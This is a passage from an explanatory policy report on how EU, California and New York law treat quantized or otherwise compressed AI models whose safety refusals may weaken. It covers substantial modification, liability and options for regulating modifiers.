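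This rule could apply to compression that makes a recruitment tool less accurate or more biased. It is less likely to apply when a model stops refusing requests that have little to do with the tool's purpose. If the compressed tool now explained how to make a poison, lawyers could disagree about whether this affects its compliance.

Providers can also avoid a new assessment by planning for later changes in the original one. Schnurr points out that they can choose strategically how broadly to define it. A provider that tested two compression methods and set a limit on lost accuracy could later use either method within that limit. This resembles the FDA's advance plans for medical devices and has the same weakness if the limits don't cover refusals.

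Changing one AI system can also affect others that nobody has modified. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different suppliers. One supplier updates its program for estimating the risks of surgery, as its approved plan allows. A ward alarm that uses those estimates to set how closely it monitors each patient then becomes less reliable, although its own software is unchanged. A developer that compresses a model could cause the same problem for companies whose high-risk products use that model.

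#### What the new provider can ask for

After a substantial modification, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. When EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, they specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A modifier could use this help to learn which of the model's refusals are fragile. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

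Companies that supply models for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a written agreement would work when a customer downloads the weights, since the developer may not know the customer exists.

None of this applies yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act takes full effect in 2028. The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to the Future of Life Institute's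 *Article 96*. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as still in preparation, so companies had little official help in deciding whether a compressed model would count as substantially modified.

### Liability for a modified product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't cover liability.

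Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law defines "substantial", the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. An outside host could meet this test if its 4-bit copy refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, even though making the copy would take far less compute than the AI Act's threshold.

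In its defence, the host could argue that the developer had expected people to compress the model and had considered this in its risk assessment, so the change was not substantial. A modifier also isn't liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A host that has rounded almost every weight would find this hard to argue, unless it can show that the original model gave the same harmful answer. Tests of both versions on the same requests would be useful evidence for either side.

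Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a product probably became defective only after they released it. A developer that compresses its own model is less able to use this defence, because it doesn't apply if a software update or substantial modification under the manufacturer's control caused the defect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would normally exclude a hobbyist who uploads a quantized model but not a host that sells access to one. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts have yet to decide how these rules apply to a chatbot's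 answers.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the number used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to need a new report. They must also follow those frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

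Under the act, a company that understands its own technology can write a precise rule for which changes to a model require a new report. The rule could cover any release with fewer bits per weight, or any drop of more than one percentage point in refusals. But it could also cover only gains in capability, and a 4-bit build would then never need a new report. The attorney general could more easily penalize a developer for breaking its own definition than for choosing a narrow one. Outside hosts have no such duties, because the act applies to companies that have used, or plan to use, enough compute to train a frontier model.

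New York's RAISE Act had a wider definition when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause would have prevented a developer from escaping the law by training a smaller model on a large one's outputs. Quantization isn't distillation and costs far less, so even this version would not have covered an outsider's 4-bit copy.

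The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The 2025 text is therefore an unreliable guide to what New York now requires, including for distilled models.

### Regulating modifiers directly or through developers

Legislators who want to close these gaps could put duties directly on modifiers. Once a model has been downloaded, the modifier is often the only party that can test the modified version. But Williams and colleagues warn that there are many modifiers, they vary widely, and their number is rising fast, so direct rules could be hard to enforce and stifle innovation. The family trees on Hugging Face included about 125,000 quantized models in February 2026, and no regulator could review a safety report for each.

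On the assumptions used earlier, running 6,400 test prompts would cost about $2 in chip time. Judging the answers, taking legal advice and keeping records would probably cost much more. A large host could spread these costs over millions of users, but a small company that adapts one model for a few customers could not.

The law could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks from later modifications, for example by restricting what modifiers can do. A regulator would then have far fewer companies to supervise. The EU Code already partly does this for models with systemic risk. Providers must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and must take into account how they release the model.

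These rules work best for hosted models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Penalizing developers heavily for other people's changes could lead them to stop publishing weights or offering fine-tuning. That would reduce some risks but leave more control with a few large companies.

Governments could also clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. Both are easier to introduce than new duties to test. However, liability law has the same limits as an indemnity clause, and it helps only if the party at fault can pay. Guidance could help careful modifiers choose a good test, but others can ignore it.

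Williams and colleagues expect that regulating the original developers will be necessary. They think rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still increase the risk to an unacceptable level. This division is sensible for very capable models, because one modifier who removes the safeguards could do serious harm.

Accidental safety losses from compression may need only a narrower rule. It could apply to companies that sell access to a modified model and have more than a certain number of users. They would have to compare the model's refusals with the original's and publish the result. This would cover the main outside hosts and exempt hobbyists. It would work only if developers also had to publish reference results and enough instructions for hosts to repeat the test.

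Under such a rule, hosts could tune their builds to the test questions unless a regulator kept some questions private. The rule also would not protect people who download a popular 4-bit file and run it themselves, because no company would be selling them access. A public library such as Hugging Face could help them by displaying test results next to the file, though someone would still have to pay for the tests.
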